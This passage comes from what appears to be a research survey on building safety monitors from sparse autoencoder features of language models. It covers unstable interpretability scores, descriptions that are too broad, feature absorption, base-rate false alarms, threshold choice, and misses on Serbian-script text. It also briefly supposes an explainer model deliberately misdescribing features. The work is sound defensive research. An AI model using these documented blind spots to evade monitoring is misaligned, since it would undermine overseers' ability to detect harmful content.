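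The scores may therefore accurately measure the descriptions, but they don't show that the model has learned anything beyond individual words. A feature that fires on the word "bomb" can score perfectly, yet be no more useful to a monitor than a keyword search. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one explainer, and recommend randomised models as a routine baseline. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing beyond individual words in trained models.

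### Repeating the same test

A score is not much help in choosing a feature if it changes every time someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much scores depend on choices that different research groups make differently. They scored roughly 250 features from each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Then they changed one thing at a time:

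- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the random draw of ten texts for the explainer, from the 100 on which the feature fires most strongly
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

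The variance within features is the amount by which one feature's score moves when the researchers change the corpus, the draw, the explainer or the wording. If every feature keeps its score, the ICC is 1. If the scores show no stable difference between features, it is about 0, and estimates can come out slightly negative. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. These are the results for the larger model, Apertus 8B:

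| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of example texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a description hardly changes its score, except in fuzzing. Scores change enormously when the explainer is shown a different set of ten texts from the same pool, although nobody would call that a change of method. Some of the effect of changing the corpus is legitimate, because a feature for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

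Some of this instability may come from the size of the test. Detection used ten positives and ten negatives, so one changed answer moves a score by 0.05. The ICC is also low when the features all have similar scores, even if each score moves only a little. The descriptions stayed similar by two automatic measures while their scores moved, which suggests that much of the noise is in the scoring. However, such measures can miss small differences in meaning. Whatever the cause, a difference between two features' scores could be chance, so it is a poor basis for a developer to choose between them.

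Rankings show the problem most clearly. When the researchers picked the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity on two different draws, the two lists overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten features out of 250 have 0.4 features in common on average. The problem doesn't show in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora.

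The same noise can be larger than the differences between SAEs. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the choice between three SAE designs for less than 7%. These percentages are approximate, and the study used one scorer and one layer per model. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws before trusting the result. Anyone who filters a classifier's inputs by score, as Dugan and colleagues did for their text detector, would have reason to do the same.

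### Weighting features by how often they fire

Published scores are often averages over an SAE's features, with each feature counting equally. In a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that a feature which fires constantly should count for more than one that hardly ever fires. If feature i has score sᵢ and fires on a share fᵢ of tokens, the weighted average is

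S = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₘsₘ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

They illustrate this with an artificial SAE that has m features for activations of d numbers. Of these features, m − d each fire on one specific pair of neighbouring words, such as "smoke alarm". The other d copy the activation, so the SAE reconstructs it perfectly without making it any easier to understand.

Suppose m is 131,072, d is 3,584, the word-pair features score 1 and the copying features score 0. The ordinary average is then 0.97. But at each token, at most one word-pair feature fires, alongside up to 3,584 copying features. If all the copying features fire, the weighted average is below 0.001.

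Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem. The researchers found that features that fire on more than 10% of tokens often seem to have no clear meaning, and that scores fall as features fire more often. When they compared several SAE designs, they found no clear pattern in the ordinary averages, but the weighted averages showed that most designs became harder to interpret as more features fired on each token.

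The right average depends on what the developer wants to know. The weighted average is a better guide to the quality of the descriptions a developer reads when inspecting a flagged text, since those belong to the features that fired on it. To search for a rare hazard, the developer needs to know about one feature that almost never fires. Its score barely affects the weighted average, so the developer has to test it separately.

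### Do better scores mean a more useful SAE?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared SAEs' interpretability scores with their performance at steering. Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it generates text, which should push the text towards the feature's concept. The team trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE received an interpretability score, from a test like detection, and a steering score, for which a judge model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

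The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of SAEs, the one with the better interpretability score is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear correlation among the densest.

The researchers then selected the features that changed the model's next-token predictions most when amplified. This greatly improved steering, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

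This is only indirect evidence about monitors, which depend on what activates a feature, not on how the feature affects the output. The study also compared whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a well-described feature makes a better classifier input than a badly described one in the same SAE. Still, it is evidence against using the average interpretability score as a general measure of an SAE's quality.

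### Comparing the scores with expert judgement

In nearly all of these tests, one language model, the explainer, writes the description, and a scorer model, sometimes the same one, rates it. An explainer could deliberately misdescribe features, and the scorer might not detect this. Kim and colleagues built *DECODE*, an interactive program, to bring human judgement back into the process, and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

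Each feature had 20 texts, five from each quarter of its range of firing strengths. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote a description of the feature. The program used Llama to score every description by fuzzing, detection and embedding, giving nine scores per feature. It also showed where the three models' descriptions agreed.

Three experts, all with research experience in interpretability, each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. They worked in three stages:

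1. They looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily. One feature, for example, fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but left "state" to another feature. This resembles a fault called feature absorption.
2. They decided whether the descriptions of each remaining feature fitted the texts on which it fired. If so, the feature was well explained.
3. For the failures, they looked for the cause. Either the explainers had missed a pattern in the wording, or they had missed one in the context, or the feature was noisy, meaning that its texts had no coherent pattern at all.

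Because nobody could judge 16,384 features in two hours, the experts gave final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on each expert's decisions sorted the rest. This method rated 45% to 51% of the features as well explained, depending on the expert, and 43% to 46% as noisy. If these estimates are right, most of the failures come from the SAE, and a better explainer would not fix them.

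However, the classifiers made more than 99% of those judgements, and their inputs included the automatic scores. The 45% to 51% figure is therefore better read as an extrapolation from about a hundred human decisions per expert, and it is not an independent check on the scores.

To check the quality of the judgements, the researchers made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers rejudged these features from the same evidence, without seeing the experts' answers. The researcher then consulted the model's reasoning and settled each case. The researchers measured agreement with the reference set by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall within each category, averages over the five categories, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers'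 decisions scored 0.23 to 0.29.

The reference set also allowed a comparison with a rule that used no human judgement. This rule applied fixed thresholds to the automatic scores and to the similarity between features' directions.

| Share of the category correctly identified | Score-only rule | Individual experts, with their classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained features | 84% | 55% to 75% |
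| Noisy features | 10% | 67% to 87% |

The rule passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained, so a developer who relied on it would accept most of the features whose firings had no pattern a person could find. The experts more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting descriptions that the reference set counts as good. Over all five categories, the rule's macro-F1 was 0.36 and the experts' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.41, so the experts' advantage was specific to catching noisy features.

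These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. The reference answers are one researcher's judgement, made with a language model's help, and the experts often disagreed about which features were "well explained" and which were "noisy". The program also directed the experts towards ambiguous features, so the 233 are harder than average, and both the rule and the classifiers might do better on the rest. The rule's default pass mark was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 or so that guessing should give. A stricter mark would have stopped more of the noisy features but also rejected more good ones.

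Random negatives may also have helped noisy features pass. If a feature fires on a mix of academic texts, the description "formal or technical writing" will separate many of them from random web text, and the detection and embedding scores will be fairly good. The experts saw only texts on which the feature fired, so they had to find something those texts had in common. One of them wanted to type in new sentences and see whether the feature fired, because he or she couldn't tell from the fixed examples what it responded to.

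## Misses and false alarms when a described feature serves as a detector

A developer who picks a feature by its description plans to build a monitor that flags every text on which the feature fires. The monitor misses a text that fits the description if the feature stays at zero, and it raises a false alarm if the feature fires on a text that doesn't fit. Researchers measure both errors with precision and recall, but they often use these terms in the opposite sense from the one the developer needs.

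### Two meanings of precision and recall

C means that a text fits the description, and F means that the feature fires on it. If the invented feature 4127 counts as firing only when its value is above 10, it fires in 80 passages, of which 60 are about disabling a safety device and 20 are about militias laying down their weapons. In this example, the explainer described the feature as "safety devices", and 400 of the 24,000 passages in the corpus mention a safety device, mostly because someone is buying, installing or testing one.

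| | Feature fires (F) | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage fits the description (C) | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Passage does not fit | 20 | 23,580 | 23,600 |
| Total | 80 | 23,920 | 24,000 |

Someone who tests the description treats it as a prediction of where the feature fires. It predicts 400 firings and only 60 of them happen, so its precision is 15%. It accounts for 60 of the 80 firings that do happen, so its recall is 75%. The developer of a monitor takes the description as the truth and the feature as the guess, which swaps the two names:

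| Quantity | Counts | For the description | For the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(F given C) | 60 of 400, or 15% | Precision | Recall |
| P(C given F) | 60 of 80, or 75% | Recall | Precision |

A monitor built on a feature whose automatic description is too broad raises few false alarms but misses most of what the description seems to cover. This breadth is the usual complaint about automatic descriptions, which are said to have high recall and low precision. A developer could easily take those terms to describe the monitor, and so expect it to catch nearly everything and overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

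Published scores therefore have to be converted before they apply to the detector. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares tests that generate texts from a description to precision, and tests that match a description to known firings to recall, but both measure the description rather than the detector. Broad descriptions score badly on the generation tests, and narrow ones score badly on the matching tests. Clarity, from *FADE*, is a generation test, so a low clarity score suggests that the detector will miss texts that fit the description. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, is the same for the description and the detector, and is 0.25 for feature 4127.

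### How often descriptions are too broad

A description that is too broad can pass testing if no test text contradicts it. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", in a dataset where "Tom" never appears without "Hello".

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the earliest measurement of the problem. It tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The sample was 300 descriptions drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the whole set. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fitted the description.

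The descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Used as detectors, the neurons therefore missed 36% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and half of their firings were false alarms. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

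Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on 16 neurons with similar descriptions to recognise the described concept. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a probe on one neuron and 0.69 for a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons. With that many inputs, the probe's performance came mostly from the annotated data, and the descriptions added little. These results are for single neurons of a 2019 model, described by the 2023 method, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's SAE features.

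Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI raised the same concern about SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They expected overly broad descriptions to become a more serious problem as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. They did not measure the precision of English descriptions, because having GPT-4 simulate enough texts would have cost too much.

Gao and colleagues instead used Neuron2Graph, which takes less compute and describes a feature by patterns of tokens. It takes a text on which the feature fires and cuts tokens from the beginning to find the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token in turn with a blank. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard that matches any token. They built each set of patterns from up to 16 firings and kept another 16 to measure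 recall.

The patterns fitted some features far better than others. For one feature they had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the feature fired on nearly every match, but almost half of its firings matched no pattern. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. Gao and colleagues also compared two SAE designs. The patterns' recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, and their precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. These ratios don't measure how often descriptions are too broad, but they favour TopK for detection, because higher recall means that a smaller share of a feature's firings match no pattern.

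Token patterns are also a poor stand-in for the concepts that matter to safety, because no short sequence of tokens captures deception or a request for help with a weapon. In *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which introduced the method, the patterns had high recall and decent precision in the first two layers of a language model, but both generally fell in deeper layers.

In the most recent check, which was informal, Dugan and colleagues asked language models to turn the descriptions of some of their features into regular expressions (exact search patterns for text), then compared the matches with the features' firings. About half of the descriptions were near perfect, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers don't report how many features they checked or how large the errors were. Their text detector relies heavily on features for single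 words and punctuation marks, such as "the word 'thorough'", which are easy to turn into a search pattern. The share of near-perfect descriptions may therefore be lower for more abstract concepts. Some of the errors may also come from the regular expressions, since a language model can misread a good description.

SAE features seem more prone than neurons to missing text that fits their description. When Puri and colleagues applied *FADE* to neurons and SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, using their own descriptions for both, the SAE features scored higher on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61), but lower on clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Their strong activations were more likely to match the description, but text written from the description was less likely to activate them more strongly than other text did. Giving the explainer 50 example texts per feature instead of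 five raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60.

He et al. give examples of descriptions that are far too broad. An early version of their explainer described one Gemma feature as "HTML tags and their attributes", but none of the texts written from this description made the feature fire strongly. After further training, the explainer described the feature as responding to opening and closing superscript tags, and every text written from that description made it fire strongly. Anyone who had used the feature to detect HTML would have missed nearly all of it.

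### When the description itself is vague

These figures all assume that someone can decide whether a text fits the description. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contained the phrase "related to". One description was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta, or mozzarella on its own. Another was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. A detector's recall can be high on one reading of its description and low on another. For a safety monitor, the unclear cases would include a news report about a cyberattack or a novel with a bomb in it.

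Boggust and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity with a small formal language. Its three basic elements are an exact string, a word in all its grammatical forms, and a category such as colours. The explainer can put these elements in sequence, list them as alternatives, or restrict them to a context such as politics. For example, it can describe a feature that fires on times of day in a particular format as "any time, followed by the exact string 'p.m.'".

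These descriptions scored about as well as ordinary English ones, and they were shorter and more stable. Given different samples of the same feature's texts, the explainer produced an identical description 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the two methods that use ordinary English.

They also asked 24 AI experts to read a feature's description, then write three phrases that should make it fire and one near miss that should not. This is a good test for a monitor because it checks whether people know where the feature stops firing. For 9 of 12 features, the experts separated the phrases from the near miss at least as well with the formal descriptions as with the English ones. One person who read the English description of the "p.m." feature took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". But the formal language can also be too broad. It described a feature for famous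 musicians as the category "musician", which wrongly suggests that the feature fires strongly on "guitarist".

### Features that miss texts like their own examples

Even a perfect description would not prevent every miss, because a feature can fire on some texts of a certain kind and stay at zero on others that look just like them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this without using descriptions. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the chance that the feature fires on a new text similar to ones it already fires on.

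For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short excerpts on which it fired, including ten from its strongest firings. GPT-4.1 mini read the excerpts and wrote ten new texts with the same property. The feature's sensitivity was the share of these texts on which it fired. In early trials, the researchers also gave the model an automatic description of the feature, but this made the new texts less likely to make the feature fire, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

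They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. A developer would have had good reason to trust all 1,347. Sensitivity and interpretability scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

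Most of the generated texts that failed to make a feature fire seem to have been genuine misses by the feature, rather than poor imitations by the language model. To check this, the researchers showed human judges a feature's excerpts alongside one further text, without revealing its source. The judges called 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of real excerpts. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. The check was small, and at least one of the judges was also an author of the study.

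Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Features missed less often in SAEs that let more features fire on each token. Sensitivity also fell with size across seven other SAE designs, in tests on smaller SAEs.

These averages probably overstate the performance of the features that a monitor would need. The study tested only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and that still fired on at least 90% of their excerpts after these were cut to about 21 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature SAE passed. The tests therefore left out features for rare hazards and features that depend on a long context. They also counted any value above zero as a success, whereas a monitor with a higher threshold would miss more.

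The results are still much better than the 16% to 38% that He and colleagues found for texts written from Neuronpedia's default descriptions. Part of the gap comes from the stricter standard in that study, which counted only values above half the feature's maximum, and part from the features that Tian and colleagues excluded. Some of it probably also arises because a short description leaves out details that example texts contain.

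High sensitivity also doesn't mean that a feature covers the concept a developer has in mind. If feature 4127 fired on every English text about removing the battery from a smoke alarm, its sensitivity to those texts would be 100%, but it could still miss the same texts in another language and nearly every other way of disabling a safety device.

### Splitting and absorption

Some misses occur because a large SAE may learn to split a concept among several features, each covering one part. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE of Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A detector that used only one of these features would miss the words the other covers.

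Descriptions can hide such splits. He and colleagues report two Llama features, one for the verb "has" and the other for "have" and "had". Neuronpedia described the first only as "Phrases indicating possession or ownership". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that a hundred or more features in a public collection of expert-written descriptions shared the description "plural nouns", so a claim about "the plural nouns feature" could refer to any of them. Detection tests don't penalise this, because they score each description on its own feature. A developer who picked one of these features might get a detector that catches only a small share of plural nouns.

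If a developer finds all the features a concept has split into, a monitor can flag a text when any of them fires, although their false alarms also add up. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by fitting a probe to the best feature, then to the best two, and so on, and checking whether the F1 score jumps. For the letter L, adding the second feature raised the score sharply. The method requires annotated data, which a developer who relies on descriptions may not have.

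Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction had absorbed some of the "starts with S" direction.

The sparsity charge in SAE training explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and its activation on the word "short" is their sum. There are two ways to reconstruct it perfectly:

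| | Features that fire on "short" | Sparsity charge |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "Starts with S" at value 1, "short" at value 1 | 2λ |
| With absorption | "Short" at value 1, with a direction equal to the sum of both | λ |

If training also multiplies the penalty by the length of the feature's direction, absorption incurs a penalty of about 1.41λ, which is still less than 2λ. So training favours a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short". Absorption can reduce the penalty in the same way whenever one concept always occurs with a more general one.

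Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of the examples, occurred only alongside another that was present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. As a detector, it would have missed a fifth of the examples containing the more common concept, although its direction still matched that concept perfectly.

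One test of whether the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter was to switch it off while the model was spelling the word. This changed the model's preference for the letter S much more than switching off any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the "starts with S" component was first removed from the feature's direction. So the information was in the model, and a linear probe on the raw activation could find it, but the feature that seemed to detect it did not fire.

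They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or let fewer features fire. Sparse SAEs tended to give first-letter features with high precision and low recall as detectors, and dense ones the reverse. The researchers consider their absorption rates an underestimate, because they counted a case only if the main features did not fire at all and a single other feature clearly took their place. Spelling is an unusually clear-cut test, since everyone agrees which words start with S, and they did not measure absorption for harmful requests or deception.

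If it does happen there, it could affect the cases a developer cares about most. Imagine an SAE with a general feature for requests to make weapons and a separate feature for one well-known nerve agent. The general feature might stay at zero on requests about that nerve agent, and nothing in its description would reveal the gap. Searching the descriptions for "weapons" might also miss the nerve-agent feature if its description mentioned only the chemical's name.

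### False alarms when harm is rare

So far the errors have mostly been misses, but features also fire on texts that don't fit their descriptions. Puri and colleagues found one that fired strongly on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words. Even a small rate of false alarms becomes a problem when nearly all the traffic is harmless.

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 70% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

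| | Messages | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 10,690 |

Only 700 of the 10,690 flagged messages are harmful, so the monitor's precision is about 6.5%. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages flagged, then

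precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The same monitor would look excellent on a test set with 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. It would flag 350 of the harmful messages and 5 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 98.6%. If only 1 in 10,000 live messages were harmful, its precision would be 0.7%. To reach 50% precision at the original rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.07% without losing any recall.

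A feature that rarely fires on harmless text can still produce a 1% false-positive rate, because it can fire on any token in a message. If it fires at random on one harmless token in 100,000, and the monitor flags a message whenever the feature fires, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token messages will trigger a false alarm. Real firings tend to cluster in certain texts, which lowers the share of messages affected. But one in 100,000 is already rare for a feature. Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired at least about once in 133,000 tokens.

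A precision of 6.5% may be acceptable if a larger model rereads the flagged messages before anyone acts on them, since they make up only about 1% of the traffic. Blocking every flagged message would be hard to defend, because 9,990 innocent messages would go unanswered. Rereading can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the 300 harmful messages the monitor missed.

### Moving the threshold

A developer can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The next table compares the monitor's errors on the same million messages at four thresholds. The rates are invented, and the second row is the monitor described above.

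| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100 | 49,950 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Low | 300 | 9,990 | 70% | 6.5% |
| High | 600 | 999 | 40% | 28.6% |
| Very high | 900 | 100 | 10% | 50% |

Going from the low threshold to the high one removes 8,991 false alarms but misses another 300 harmful messages. The right choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how many messages the reviewers can read.

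Raising the threshold sometimes reduces false alarms without adding misses. Feature 4127 fires at some level in 200 passages, of which 60 are about disabling a safety device, so a monitor that flags every firing has a precision of 30%. Raising the threshold to 10 removes 120 passages with no clear pattern and keeps all 60 relevant ones, which increases precision to 75%. Raising it to 30 also removes the passages about militias, but it misses 48 of the 60 relevant ones.

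Lowering the threshold on an SAE feature can raise recall only so far. The feature's value is never negative and is exactly zero on most texts, so a threshold low enough to catch a harmful message that scores zero would flag every text. If the feature fires at all on only 70% of harmful messages, no useful threshold gives a recall above 70%. A raw-activation probe doesn't have this limit, because it can give different scores to texts on which the feature is zero.

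A developer could instead use the number that the encoder computes before the SAE sets low values to zero, as Gao and colleagues did when they fitted classifiers to single features on 61 annotated datasets. Texts that all scored zero then get different scores, so a lower threshold can catch some of them. Lowering the threshold may not help much with absorption, since the encoder has learned to keep the feature from firing on the texts where absorption occurs.

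Choosing a threshold requires annotated data, because a feature's description doesn't include one. The highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia is an unreliable guide, since new texts can exceed it several times over. A developer who chose a feature to avoid collecting examples would still need harmful examples to estimate the monitor's recall and a large sample of ordinary traffic to estimate its false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate were 0.07%, a sample of 1,000 harmless messages would produce no false alarms about half the time.

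## Whether descriptions hold in other languages, wordings and datasets

An explainer describes a feature using one corpus, often English web text, and more than one description may fit. Suppose every passage on which feature 4127 fires is in English. "Disabling safety devices" and "disabling safety devices, in English" then fit equally well, and the corpus provides no basis for adding the qualifier. The difference matters only when the monitor receives a message in another language. The same problem can arise with an unfamiliar wording, format or subject.

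### The interpretability illusion

Researchers encountered this problem before language models wrote descriptions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They took 624,712 sentences from four datasets, picked neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values.

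In Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion.

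Pairs of annotators then read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that came from random directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

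A direction's description can change between datasets partly because each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along the direction come from a different region for each dataset. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction will often resemble one another even if the direction represents nothing. Some annotators also found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

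Some patterns held across all four datasets. The researchers counted how often a word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as a neuron's value rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs in any single dataset and 1.9% in all four, which is small but still far above chance.

This is an old result about neurons, which often mix concepts that SAEs are meant to separate. It also relied only on the top ten sentences. SAE features may well respond to fewer unrelated patterns, but their descriptions also usually come from a single corpus.

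### One sentence in two alphabets

When a description fails on a new dataset, it is hard to tell why, because the new dataset differs from the old one in many ways. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, kept the meaning of the text fixed and varied its form. Serbian suits this because its speakers write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. For example, "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word for Belgrade.

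Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. A program converted the Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the sentences, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected the bad ones. Karne then ran every version through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token.

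The first question was whether any features respond to meaning at all. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features that fired on both, divided by the number that fired on at least one. These are averages over the model's layers:

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
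| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English original and an unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its reworded Russian translation have three times as much feature overlap as two unrelated sentences, so some features seem to respond to meaning across languages.

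Karne then tested individual features that had Neuronpedia descriptions written by Claude Sonnet. To be included, a feature had to fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model also discarded descriptions that concerned spelling, formatting or a particular language. The remaining descriptions, such as "political leaders" and "Olympic athletes", name a subject. If such a description is right, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian.

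Each feature and each sentence that qualified it form one pair. For a version c of the sentences, such as Serbian in Cyrillic,

miss rate(c) = (pairs in which the feature does not fire on version c) / (all pairs)

At layer 53, the deepest of the four layers for which Neuronpedia had descriptions, there were 1,392 pairs. In about 480 of them the feature did not fire on the Cyrillic version, which gives a miss rate of 34.6%. The full results are:

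| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences across the two scripts, about four times the 7.3% they missed for English paraphrases. The feature descriptions don't indicate this difference. One feature described as "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

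The features still responded to meaning in Serbian, since they failed to fire on unrelated Serbian sentences about 95% of the time at this layer. Smaller models had the same problem. At the deepest layer tested in each, the Serbian miss rate was 32.6% for Gemma 3 12B and 53.8% for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 10.0% and 5.9% for English paraphrases.

### Why the alphabet matters and what the misses mean

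A translator may have shifted the emphasis of a sentence, or a Serbian phrase may be slightly more general than the English one, and differences like these could explain the gap between English and Serbian. They cannot explain the gap between the two Serbian versions, which contain the same words in the same order and so have the same meaning. A feature that responded only to meaning would respond the same way to both.

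The two versions use different characters, so the model splits them into tokens differently. The Cyrillic version needs about 15% more tokens. Karne found that the difference in tokenization explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap, but that check covered all the features that fired, not just the misses.

The amount of training data is a more likely cause. English accounts for 40% to 45% of the pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for under 0.3%. Serbians are also thought to use the Latin alphabet more than Cyrillic, in a ratio of about 70 to 30. The miss rates rise as the text gets rarer, but three languages are too few to establish the cause.

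The figures also depend on the choice of English and Russian as anchors, the languages in which a feature had to fire to enter the test. The English paraphrases and Russian originals are rewordings of the texts Karne used to select the features, which lowers their miss rates. Serbian had no such advantage, so Karne treats the size of the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. The comparison between scripts avoids this problem because neither Serbian version was an anchor, and one anchor used the Latin alphabet while the other used Cyrillic.

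The anchors could also make the results too optimistic for a developer, because they excluded every feature that fires only on English. A developer who picks a feature by its description has no such filter and could choose one that never fires on Serbian.

Karne cautions that, for some misses, a related, more general feature may fire in place of the missing one, for example one for politics in place of one for political leaders. The information would then still be present, as it is in cases of absorption, and a classifier with many inputs could use it. A monitor that relied on the missing feature alone would not flag the text. Such a monitor might do better than these figures suggest if it used the feature's highest value over the whole text, because Karne counted a miss whenever the feature did not fire at the last token.

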